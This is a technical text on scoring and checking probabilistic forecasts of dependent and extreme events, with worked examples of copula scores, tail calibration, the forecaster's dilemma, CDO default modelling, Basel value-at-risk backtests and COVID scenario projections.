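The **copula log score** is −ln *c* at the transformed values, the dependence part of the joint log score. For the storm above, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 has a density of 2.07, so it scores −0.73, against 0 for independence. If the flood had been 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, the density would have been 0.19 and the score 1.67. If 0.5 is the right correlation, the Gaussian forecast scores 0.14 lower (better) than independence per storm on average.

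**Rosenblatt transform.** This takes the quantities one at a time and transforms each by its forecast distribution *given* the ones before it:

*u*₁ = *F*₁(*x*), *u*₂ = *F*₂(*y* given *x*).

With a correlation of 0.5, a wind 1.2 standard deviations above its mean raises the expected flood by 0.6 standard deviations and narrows its range. The flood's value then falls from 0.93 to 0.85, because a strong wind makes a high flood less surprising. If the joint forecast is right, the transformed values are independent and evenly spread, so any pattern in them is evidence against the forecast.

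The result for a single observation depends on the order of the quantities. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, gives an example in which two standard normal quantities have a correlation of 0.9 and come out at 2 and 0. Starting with the quantity at 2 gives 0.977 and 0.000018. Starting with the other gives 0.5 and 0.999998. A test that flags only very small values would catch this outcome only in the first order.

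The organiser also cannot try both orders and keep the more striking result. In the simplest case that Covington and Miller (2026) describe in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, this doubles the false alarm rate. Pournaderi instead combines the evidence from many random orders and recalibrates the test by simulation. When errors were confined to a few quantities, this raised the detection rate by 3 to 6 percentage points over a single random order. Pournaderi also tested a Gaussian risk model of nine currencies, refitted every year, on data from 2016 to 2025. In calm years the test rejected the model at close to the intended false alarm rate, and it flagged the Brexit vote, the COVID pandemic, and episodes in 2022 and 2025.

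**Rank histograms** suit forecasts that consist of simulated futures. The organiser reduces each future, and the actual outcome, to a single number and records where the outcome ranks among the futures. Over many forecasts, each rank should come up equally often.

One possible summary is the average rank, which is the mean of the ranks that each quantity's value gets among the futures. Suppose ten quantities tend to move together but the forecaster simulates them independently. In the simulated futures, highs and lows cancel out and the average stays near the middle. In reality all ten are often high or low together, so the outcome ranks near the top or the bottom and the histogram is U-shaped. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) derives this from the variances. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen found that ranges that are too narrow can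 produce the same U shape, so they advise checking the marginals first.

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that almost any summary is valid, so the organiser may as well pick ones that are easy to interpret. They use the mean of the quantities for location, the variance across them for scale, and the closeness of neighbouring quantities, relative to that variance, for dependence. They simulated 10,000 outcomes of ten quantities, with 20 futures each, and introduced one error at a time. The dependence summary reacted to wrong correlations but not to wrong means or variances. The scale summary reacted to both wrong variances and wrong correlations, because quantities that move together are also less spread out. When they used the energy score as the summary, nearly every error gave a histogram of the same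 shape, so it is good for detecting an error but bad for identifying which one. Their dependence measure also requires a meaningful notion of neighbouring quantities, which exists for hours or places but not for a list of unrelated risks.

Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, also give a transform for the copula as a whole. It starts from the forecast probability that every quantity is no higher than its observed value. For the storm, under independence, this is 0.88 × 0.93, or about 0.83. These probabilities aren't uniformly distributed even when the forecast is correct; for two independent quantities, about 60% of them are below 0.25. The forecast copula determines their expected distribution, and correcting for it turns the storm's 0.83 into 0.98. If the forecast is correct, the corrected values should again give a flat histogram. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with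 Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) recommends this check together with a separate one for each marginal.

### No score ranks copulas alone

Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that forecasters cannot, in general, be ranked on forecasts of the dependence alone, because no score for a copula alone always gives the true copula the best expected result.

The proof relies on mixtures. Suppose wind and flood in a region are independent within summer and within winter, but both are much higher in winter. If a score for copulas worked, independence would have the best expected score in each season. The expected score over the whole year is an average of the two, so independence would also have the best expected score for the year. But wind and flood are strongly dependent over the whole year, since both are high in winter and low in summer, so the score would favor the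 wrong copula.

The copula log score can go wrong in the same way when the marginals are wrong. Suppose wind and flood are independent, and two forecasters both set the mean of each quantity one standard deviation too low. One correctly forecasts independence, and the other forecasts a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. Most transformed values are then high for both quantities, which looks like dependence, so the forecaster with the wrong copula scores better by an average of 0.14 per storm.

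If all forecasters share the same correct marginals, any strictly proper score can compare their copulas. For other cases, Fissler and Hoga propose a two-step test that compares the marginal forecasts first, then compares the copulas only if the marginals are about equally good. In their simulation of five quantities, two forecasters had equally inaccurate marginals, but one had a worse copula. With small errors in the marginals, the test attributed the difference to the copula in 59% of samples of 150 observations and 89% of samples of 300. With large errors, these rates fell to 24% and 50%.

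They also compared models of five stock market indices on 223 trading days in 2022. Two of the models, t-DCC and t-GAS, did about equally well on the individual indices, with average log scores of −13.80 and −13.85. Their copula scores were −1.33 and −1.11, a significant difference in favour of t-DCC. The full joint score would also have favoured t-DCC, but it would not have shown that the advantage came from how the model handled dependence between the indices.

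### Yes/no events

Sklar's theorem gives a unique copula only for continuous quantities. For two yes/no events, the joint table depends on the copula at only one point. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.74 gives forecaster D's 5% chance that the grid and the generator both fail, and so does a t copula with a suitable correlation. The two copulas give different probabilities of failure at other thresholds, but storms scored only as "failed" or "held" cannot distinguish them, however many are scored. If a continuous quantity underlies the event, such as hours without power, the organiser can ask for its distribution instead.

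The other tools also work less well for quantities that aren't continuous. Ziel and Berk proposed a score that combines marginals and copula, but they note that it is no longer strictly proper for such quantities. The Rosenblatt transform needs an added random draw. If a forecaster gave the grid a 10% chance of failing and it fails, the transformed value is drawn at random between 0.9 and 1, which keeps the test valid but adds noise.

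A simpler measure of dependence for two events is the odds ratio, the odds of B when A happens divided by the odds of B when it doesn't. In terms of the table's four cells, it equals (both × neither)/(A only × B only). For D this is (0.05 × 0.85)/(0.05 × 0.05) = 17, and for forecaster I it is 1. The marginals limit the range of a correlation, but the odds ratio can take any value from zero to infinity whatever the marginals are. Together with the marginals, it determines the whole table.

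Suppose that in a hundred storms, both supplies fail in five, each supply fails alone in five, and neither fails in 85. The observed odds ratio is 17, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 79. The counts can be easier to interpret. Forecaster I expected one double failure, and if that forecast is right, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%.

The seasons problem also affects odds ratios. If each supply fails independently with probability 1% in mild storms and 19% in severe ones, and half the storms are severe, then the odds ratio over all storms is 2.2. A forecaster who correctly forecast independence in every storm would look wrong. It is safer to sum each forecaster's probabilities of a double failure over all storms and compare the total with the number of double failures that occurred.

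### Structured credit before 2008

A well-known failure of a dependence forecast involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank pools many loans or mortgage securities and sells claims on the pool in slices. The junior slices absorb the first losses, so the senior ones lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The chance of that depends heavily on how closely the defaults are linked. If ten loans each have a 10% risk of default, the probability that all ten default is one in ten billion if they are independent, and one in ten if they always default together (Lesniewski, 2019, *Interest Rate and Credit Models*).

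Before the crisis, the market's standard tool was the Gaussian copula, often with a single correlation for the entire pool. This copula has no tail dependence. Frey and McNeil had already warned that the way a model links defaults matters at least as much for a portfolio's total loss as its default probabilities for the individual borrowers.

Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast rate. Because these defaults had a common cause, they count as something closer to one observation than to hundreds. If such securities defaulted only in crises that made 28% of them default, the 0.12% forecast would imply one such crisis about every 1,170 years. Hardly anyone would defend that frequency, but one crisis can't strictly refute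 it.

The two totals don't show how much of the error lay in the default probabilities of the underlying loans and how much in the links. A simplified pool gives an idea. Assume a very large number of similar loans, each with default probability *p*, and a Gaussian copula in which every pair has correlation ρ. The probability that more than a share *x* of the loans default is then

Φ([Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)]/√ρ),

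where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Let the senior slice lose money if more than 20% of the loans default.

| Assumptions | Chance that the senior slice loses money |
|---|---|
| Loans default at 5%, Gaussian copula, correlation 0.1 | 0.37% |
| The same, but correlation 0.3 | 4.3% |
| The same as the first row, but t copula with 4 degrees of freedom | 5.4% |
| Loans default at 15%, Gaussian copula, correlation 0.1 | 23% |
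| Loans default at 15%, Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 27% |

Getting the dependence wrong makes the slice 12 to 15 times as risky as forecast, while getting the loans' default rate wrong makes it about 60 times as risky. The popular account that the copula formula caused the disaster is therefore at best incomplete. If the 5% default rate is right, no copula can push the slice's risk above 25%, because if more than 20% of the loans defaulted more than a quarter of the time, the average default rate would exceed 5%.

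But errors in the marginals and errors in the copula are hard to separate, because a mistake about all the loans at once is also a mistake about their dependence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that house prices hold up and 3% of the loans default, and a 10% chance that prices fall and 23% default. Each loan's default probability is then 5%, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.08, yet the senior slice loses money 10% of the time. A forecaster who had studied only years of rising prices would estimate a 3% default probability for each loan and find no correlation between defaults, so leaving out house prices would make both the marginals and the copula wrong.

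## Scoring forecasts of extremes without rewarding false alarms

Judging forecasts only after a disaster favours anyone who predicts disaster all the time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives examples. After the 2008 crisis, newspapers sought out economists who had predicted it and credited them with unusual foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison in 2012 for failing to warn the public, though the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

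### Grading only the disasters

Suppose a damaging storm hits on 10 of 1,000 days. Forecaster A gives it a 50% chance every day, B gives it 1% and C gives it 99%.

| Forecaster | Average log score, ten storm days | Average log score, all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B (1%) | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| C (99%) | 0.01 | 4.56 |

On the storm days alone, C scores best and B worst. Over all days the order reverses, and B, whose 1% forecast matches the true frequency, scores best by a wide margin. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an honest forecaster can score worst on the days people remember.

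Giving disasters extra weight rewards exaggerated forecasts, as scoring only the disasters does, but to a lesser degree. If the organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their true probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. With the log score and a tenfold weight on storm days, someone who believes the chance of a storm is 1% should report (10 × 0.01)/(10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%. Scoring only storm days gives quiet days a weight of zero, and the best report is then 100%. Selecting cases by the forecast itself, or by something known in advance such as the season, doesn't cause this problem. For example, checking how often storms followed forecasts above 20% is an ordinary calibration test.

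Lerch and colleagues simulated a partly predictable quantity and compared three forecasters. The first knew the predictable part and described the remaining uncertainty correctly. The second always gave the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but shifted every forecast up by 2.5, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1.

| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
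|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the highest outcomes only if the quantity is hard to predict. When the perfect forecaster could foresee most of the variation, they scored better on the extremes as well. Earthquakes and recessions are hard to predict, so the dilemma is worst for them.

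The same reversal appeared in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation on the quarters from 1985 to 2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model whose parameters and volatility changed over time had a better log score than a simple model with constant volatility (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). On the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simple model scored better, with 1.63 against 2.02. When they graded only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed, implausibly, to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

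The problem also affects a current argument about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that three such models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken. They concluded that the models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show this pattern, because choosing the most extreme outcomes selects cases where the weather went well beyond its expected value.

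One study tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes against the physics-based ensemble of ECMWF, the European weather centre. For heat records two days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the ensemble on a proper tail score over all cases, but 3% worse on the cases in which a record fell. About 99% of its gain came from cases without a record. This is a real improvement because false alarms are harmful, but it isn't evidence of better forecasts when a record does fall. The ranking also depends on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. When scored against ECMWF's own analyses, the other three AI systems generally did worse than the ensemble at the record threshold for heat.

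### Scores that keep the quiet days

A proper score for extremes has to cover every case. Let *t* be the threshold, *y* the outcome, *F* the forecast's cumulative distribution function and *f* its density. The censored likelihood score is the log score for a forecast that treats everything up to the threshold as a single outcome:

−ln *f*(*y*) if *y* > *t*, and −ln *F*(*t*) if *y* ≤ *t*.

The threshold-weighted score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with the squared error added up only over the thresholds above *t*:

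∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*, with *z* running from *t* to infinity,

where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A smooth weight *w*(*z*) inside the integral can replace the sharp cut-off. This weight applies to thresholds, not to outcomes, so the score stays proper.

An outcome-weighted score is zero if the outcome *y* is at or below the threshold *t*. If *y* > *t*, it is the score of the forecast distribution conditional on the outcome exceeding *t*. With the log score, this gives −ln[*f*(*y*)/(1 − *F*(*t*))], the conditional likelihood score.

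In the hospital example, the batteries last four hours, so *t* = 4. Suppose forecasters S and L both use an exponential distribution for the time without mains power in a storm, with a mean of one hour for S and two hours for L. S then gives an outage longer than four hours a probability of e⁻⁴ = 1.8%, and L gives it e⁻² = 13.5%.

| Score | Up to four hours: S | Up to four hours: L | Six hours: S | Six hours: L |
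|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored likelihood | 0.018 | 0.145 | 6.00 | 3.69 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 1.97 | 1.68 |
| Outcome-weighted CRPS | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Suppose two of the next hundred storms cause six-hour outages and the rest cause outages of less than four hours. On the two long outages alone, L has a censored score of 7.4 and S has 12.0, where lower is better. Over all hundred storms, S has the better censored score, 13.8 against 21.6, and the better threshold-weighted CRPS, 3.95 against 5.15. The censored score gave a similar result in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, again ranking the perfect forecaster first, with 0.16 against 0.20 for the long-run distribution and 2.21 for the extremist.

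The outcome-weighted CRPS is a proper score, but it still puts L ahead, by 0.94 to 1.54, because it measures only how well the length of long outages was forecast, and L is closer on that. L forecast about 13 long outages in a hundred storms and only two happened, but this doesn't affect the score. An organiser who uses an outcome-weighted score should therefore add a separate score for whether the outage exceeds four hours. With log scores, the two add up to exactly the censored score. For a six-hour outage, S gets 4 for the probability and 2 for the length, for a total of 6.

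*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) recommends the threshold-weighted CRPS over the outcome-weighted one for severe weather. The outcome-weighted score jumps at the threshold, so a small difference in the measured outcome can change it a lot. It is also undefined when none of a forecaster's simulated futures exceeds the threshold, which is common for rare events.

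All these scores discard information. If S is right, it needs about 27 storms to lead L by two standard errors on the ordinary log score, and about 34 on the censored score. If L is right, it needs about 42 and 81 storms respectively for the same lead over S. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. The difference in ordinary log scores is the logarithm of that ratio. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores did not consistently detect differences better than ordinary ones, even in a simulation designed to favour them.

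A more serious problem arises if nothing in the sample exceeds the threshold. The censored and threshold-weighted scores then favour the forecast that gave the tail less probability, as happens with rare yes/no events that never occur. In one of the simulations, the outcomes came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the tests compared a light-tailed forecast with a mixture closer to the truth. With 100 outcomes per test, raising the threshold made the tests choose the light-tailed forecast more often and the mixture hardly ever. Weighted scores are therefore more useful for showing *where* two forecasters differ than for proving that they do. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) also describes this trade-off.

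### Wind and rain together

A compound event can do great damage even if none of its parts is extreme. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) therefore extends threshold weighting to several quantities. For one quantity, the threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome. For several quantities, the organiser transforms the simulated futures and the outcome in a similar way, then applies the energy score, which is computed from the distances between them.

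Suppose a storm is dangerous when both the wind exceeds 25 metres per second and the rain exceeds 50 millimetres. The organiser leaves the dangerous futures unchanged and moves all the others to the corner point (25, 50). Two forecasters simulate a hundred futures each. Both sets contain the same number of windy futures and the same number of wet ones, but one future in the first set is both windy and wet, compared with five in the second. Each of these dangerous futures has a wind of 28 and rainfall of 54, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the corner.

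If *p* is the share of dangerous futures, the score is 5*p*² when the storm isn't dangerous and 5(1 − *p*)² when it matches the simulated dangerous ones. The first forecaster scores 0.0005 or 4.90, respectively, and the second scores 0.0125 or 4.51. In this simple case, the score is five times the Brier score for "both thresholds exceeded". The factor of five is the distance into the danger zone, so more severe storms count for more. The organiser should put wind and rain on comparable scales before measuring distances, because otherwise their relative weight depends on the units.

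Unlike for a single quantity, there is no standard transformation for wind and rain together. Replacing each wind or rain value below its threshold with the threshold also gives credit for forecasting storms that are only windy or only wet, which suits a planner who loses money in those too. If the forecasters supply a joint density *f*, the censored score extends directly to −ln *f*(wind, rain) for a dangerous storm and −ln(1 − P(dangerous)) for any other.

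### Tail calibration

These scores compare forecasters but don't show whether the best one's tail probabilities are reliable. An ordinary calibration histogram can hide errors in the tail. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each day a forecaster chooses at random between a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The histogram is flat because the two errors cancel out. But the chance of an outcome above 0.9 is 10%, while the forecaster gives it 5% on some days and 55% on others, an average of 30%.

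Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the check into two parts. The first is occurrence, which compares the number of outcomes above the threshold with the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The second is severity. For each outcome above the threshold, the organiser calculates

(*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*))/(1 − *F*(*t*)),

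the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than *y*, given that it exceeds *t*. For a six-hour outage and a threshold of four hours, this is 0.86 under S and 0.63 under L. Over many long outages, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The diagnostic plot combines occurrence and severity. For each *u* between 0 and 1, it shows the number of exceedances with a severity value of at most *u*, divided by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities. A tail-calibrated forecast gives a curve close to the diagonal. The height of the curve at the right-hand end is the occurrence ratio. Suppose eight of 200 storms cause an outage longer than four hours. S's exceedance probabilities sum to 3.7, so its curve ends at 2.2, and long outages are more than twice as frequent as forecast. If the curve ends near 1 but falls below the diagonal in the middle, the frequency is right but the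 extremes are more severe than forecast. Plotting several thresholds is more informative, since a miscalibration that grows with the threshold suggests that the forecast tail has the wrong shape.

Allen and colleagues applied this to 81,548 next-day rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The highest threshold was 15 millimetres, which rainfall exceeds about one time in 200. The raw ECMWF forecasts were badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. Two statistical corrections, which differed only in whether they assumed a logistic or a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, made the forecasts much more reliable overall. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better, so anyone choosing by average score would have picked it, but its tail was too light and it stayed badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The GEV version was calibrated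 both overall and in the tail, though not perfectly. At 15 millimetres it passed the test of severity (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the test of frequency (p = 0.04). Such a borderline failure means little, because the tests treat every forecast as independent and nearby stations often get the same rain.

A good tail score doesn't guarantee tail calibration. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many exceedances as occurred. All four AI systems had better tail scores than the ensemble, but U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast 2.2 and 2.5 times as many exceedances as occurred, and WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen only about two thirds as many. These ratios rest on 28 exceedances, some of them probably from the same heatwave, so only the ensemble's excess is large enough to trust. *Enforcing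 tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds that training a model on a weighted score doesn't guarantee tail calibration.

Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, is easy to achieve, since a forecaster can do it by giving the long-run distribution every day. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the check within groups of similar cases, such as days with low and high pressure. The long-run forecast fails this check, but each group contains fewer extremes to test against.

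### What no score can settle

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds for any true distribution, as long as heavier-tailed alternatives exist. Mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one gives such a forecast. Its expected score falls short of the best possible by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount, which goes to zero as λ does. But the heavier-tailed part still dominates far enough out, however small λ is.

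Suppose S's exponential distribution is right, and another forecaster mixes in 0.1% of a distribution under which the chance of an outage longer than *x* hours is 1/(1 + *x*)². This raises the forecast chance of an outage longer than 20 hours by a factor of about 1,100, from 2 in a billion to 2.3 in a million, but worsens the expected log score by less than 0.0002 per storm. The opposite error is more dangerous and just as hard to detect, because if the mixture is right and S ignores the heavy-tailed part, S also loses less than 0.0002 per storm.

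Asking for a tail property, such as the longest possible outage, instead of a whole distribution doesn't help, because no score can always favour the correct answer on average. Suppose one did. The answer 10 hours would score better on average when the maximum is 10 hours, and the answer 50 would score better when it is 50. Now suppose the outage comes from the 50-hour distribution with some probability and from the 10-hour distribution otherwise. Each answer's expected score changes in a straight line with that probability, so at some point between the two extremes the answers tie. But the longest possible outage in any such mixture is 50 hours, so 50 should score strictly better. The same argument covers the index that describes how slowly a tail thins out, and a coefficient that describes how quickly *joint* extremes become rarer.

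Allen and colleagues show that using many scores together doesn't solve the problem. If a collection of proper scores could always detect a tail that is too heavy, the largest gap between the forecast and the truth across the collection would be infinite whenever the true tail was heavier than the forecast's. The collection would then separate right tails from wrong ones but not rank the wrong ones, which is a problem because all real forecasters are somewhat wrong.

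The theorem concerns the limiting behaviour of tails, but planners usually need something less general. Organisers can score the probability of exceeding a stated threshold in the usual way. They can also score a high quantile, such as the outage length *q* that only 1% of storms exceed. The penalty is 0.01 × (*q* − *y*) if the actual outage *y* is shorter than *q* and 0.99 × (*y* − *q*) if it is longer. A forecaster who reports five hours gets a penalty of 0.02 for a three-hour outage and 3.96 for a nine-hour one. Expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond the quantile, has no proper score of its own, but it can be scored jointly with the quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that people often want these quantities, and that the tail index is only a tool for estimating them.

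Lack of data remains a problem even for these quantities. Under the mixture above, an outage longer than 20 hours happens about once in 440,000 storms. It is legitimate to score a forecast at that threshold, but nobody will have enough outcomes to do so.

### Which tool to use

The choice depends mainly on the form of the forecast.

| Form of the forecast | Score, over all cases | Check on the tail |
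|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding one threshold | Log score | Occurrence ratio |
| Full distribution with a density | Ordinary log score for the ranking, censored likelihood score to see whether the difference is in the tail | Tail calibration plot at several thresholds |
| Simulated futures | Threshold-weighted CRPS, or the threshold-weighted energy score for joint extremes | Occurrence ratio, and severity if enough futures exceed the threshold |

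When forecasts are sets of simulated futures, their scores need a correction to be comparable across sets of different sizes. Van Velthoven and colleagues average the term that credits a forecast for its spread only over pairs of different futures, so that small sets don't lose points for their size.

The organiser should base the threshold on the loss and fix it before any outcomes arrive. If too few outcomes exceed it, adding a lower threshold helps, provided that the report gives the number of exceedances at both. Even with ten exceedances, two standard errors on the occurrence ratio are about 60%, so a forecaster whose probabilities are half what they should be can still pass.

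## Backtesting forecasts on whole scenarios

Enough extremes can take decades to occur, so organisers also backtest forecasts on past events. Each test of a joint forecast covers a whole scenario, meaning all the linked outcomes of one period, such as the power failures, floods and road closures of one storm season.

### The procedure

1. Choose the periods by a rule written down in advance, such as every storm season from 2006 to 2025. Picking the seasons with famous floods would favour forecasters who always predict floods, as scoring only the disasters does.
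2. Freeze the information at the start of each period. Forecasters may use only what existed then, in the version that existed then. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures.
3. Collect the joint forecast, with a probability for every cell, including "none of these" where the list needs it.
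4. Resolve every event, including those that didn't happen, and find the cell that occurred.
5. Give each forecaster one score per scenario, normally the log score of that cell.
6. Average the scores over the scenarios, and calculate the uncertainty from how much they vary between scenarios.

The rule should also cover missing records. If a flood destroyed the generator log, leaving out that season would remove the most important evidence. Periods shouldn't overlap, or one flood would count twice. They should also be far enough apart that whatever links the events within one period has mostly gone by the next. For example, if the same faulty generator stays in the basement for five seasons, those seasons aren't five independent tests of a forecaster.

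### Why the scenario is the unit

Suppose a backtest has 10 scenarios with 20 questions each. That gives 200 answers, but a forecaster who misjudged the flood probably did badly on every question that depended on it. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for this. With *T* scenarios, *N* questions in each, a variance of σ² for the score on one question, and a correlation of ρ between any two scores in the same scenario, the variance of the average score is

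σ²(1 − ρ)/(*N* × *T*) + σ²ρ/*T*.

Asking more questions per scenario shrinks the first term but not the second. The 200 answers carry as much information as *NT*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is 200/10.5, or about 19.

| Layout | Total questions | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios of 20 questions | 200 | 19 | 69 |
| 10 scenarios of 200 questions | 2,000 | 20 | 96 |
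| 20 scenarios of 10 questions | 200 | 36 | 105 |
| 40 scenarios of 5 questions | 200 | 67 | 143 |

Ignoring the correlation between answers within a scenario can make noise look like a real difference between forecasters. If one forecaster leads another by an average of 0.07 per question and the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5, the lead is two standard errors for 200 independent answers. If answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the lead is only 0.6 standard errors.

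The ρ in the formula is the correlation between scores, or between leads when two forecasters are compared, not between the events. The organiser can avoid estimating it by averaging a forecaster's lead within each scenario and running an ordinary t-test on the ten averages. The lead must then be about 2.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

Scoring on a single scenario also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a hidden fair coin that decides whether every other coin in a series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. Taken alone, each of these coins has a 50% chance of heads. A forecaster can say 50% every time, or bet on the hidden coin and say 2/3 every time. The last row of the table adds a forecaster whose joint forecast allows for both possibilities. The figures are expected total log scores for 20 coins, and lower is better.

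| Forecaster | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | 12.7 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Says 50% for each coin | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Gives the joint forecast | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

If one entrant in a contest bets on heads and another on tails, one of them beats the honest 50% forecaster about 82% of the time. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate backtest periods, each with its own forecast date, so that an event such as the 2024 US election affects only one of them. Over ten periods, a gambler would have to guess right about nine times to beat the joint forecaster, and the probability of doing so is about 1%.

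### Banks' value-at-risk tests

The longest-running backtest of tail forecasts is in banking. A bank's value at risk is the loss that the bank forecasts it will exceed on only 1% of trading days. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced rules for testing banks' models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and the current version is in its *Internal models approach*. Supervisors count the "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which the loss was larger than the forecast. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

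A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the multiplier that sets its capital requirement stays at 1.50. With five to nine, the bank is in the amber zone, and the multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to 2.00 or the supervisor forbids the model. A day with a missing profit figure or forecast counts as an exception, so a bank cannot lower its count by omitting data.

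The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of each result if the days are independent.

| Losses the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

A model with twice the stated rate of exceptions passes the test in almost half of all years. Lowering the cut-off would catch more bad models but reject more good ones. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off makes both errors rare. More data would reduce both errors. With 1,000 days and a cut-off of 16 exceptions, an accurate model fails about 5% of the time and a model with twice the stated rate passes about 15% of the time.

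Real exceptions tend to come in runs, because markets stay turbulent for weeks. A model that doesn't adjust for turbulence could have the right long-run average but an exception rate of 4% in one year out of five and 0.25% in the others. It would land in the amber or red zone in 97% of turbulent years and almost never in calm ones. Backtesting it on four calm years in a row would cover 1,000 trading days but give little indication of how it would perform in the fifth year.

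A bank's model forecasts the loss on the positions held at the end of one day, but traders change those positions the next day. The bank therefore calculates both its actual result and the result it would have had without trading, and counts exceptions on each. Supervisors use the higher count. The result without trading tests the model under its own assumption that positions stay fixed, and the bank can calculate it by revaluing the unchanged portfolio at the new prices.

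### Projections whose assumptions failed

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates projections whose assumptions often didn't hold. When an unexpected variant emerged, for example, epidemiologists couldn't rerun the epidemic without it. The Hub combined projections from four to nine modelling teams in each of 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round covered 12 to 52 weeks under four sets of assumptions, such as fast or slow vaccination combined with a more or a less transmissible variant. The Hub uses "scenario" for each set of assumptions, not for the outcomes, which are weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

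New variants broke the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The grading separated bad assumptions from bad modelling in two stages:

- When an unforeseen variant passed half of national infections, they dropped the rest of that round. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
- For the remaining weeks, they kept the assumptions closest to what had happened, judged by data on vaccination and on the variants. Where the data couldn't separate two sets, they kept both.

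On the remaining 292 weeks, the combined projection's errors were 39% to 58% lower than those of a model that held the epidemic at its current level, measured by a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses. The projection did worse than another project's forecasts, but those were made only four weeks ahead and could use much newer data.

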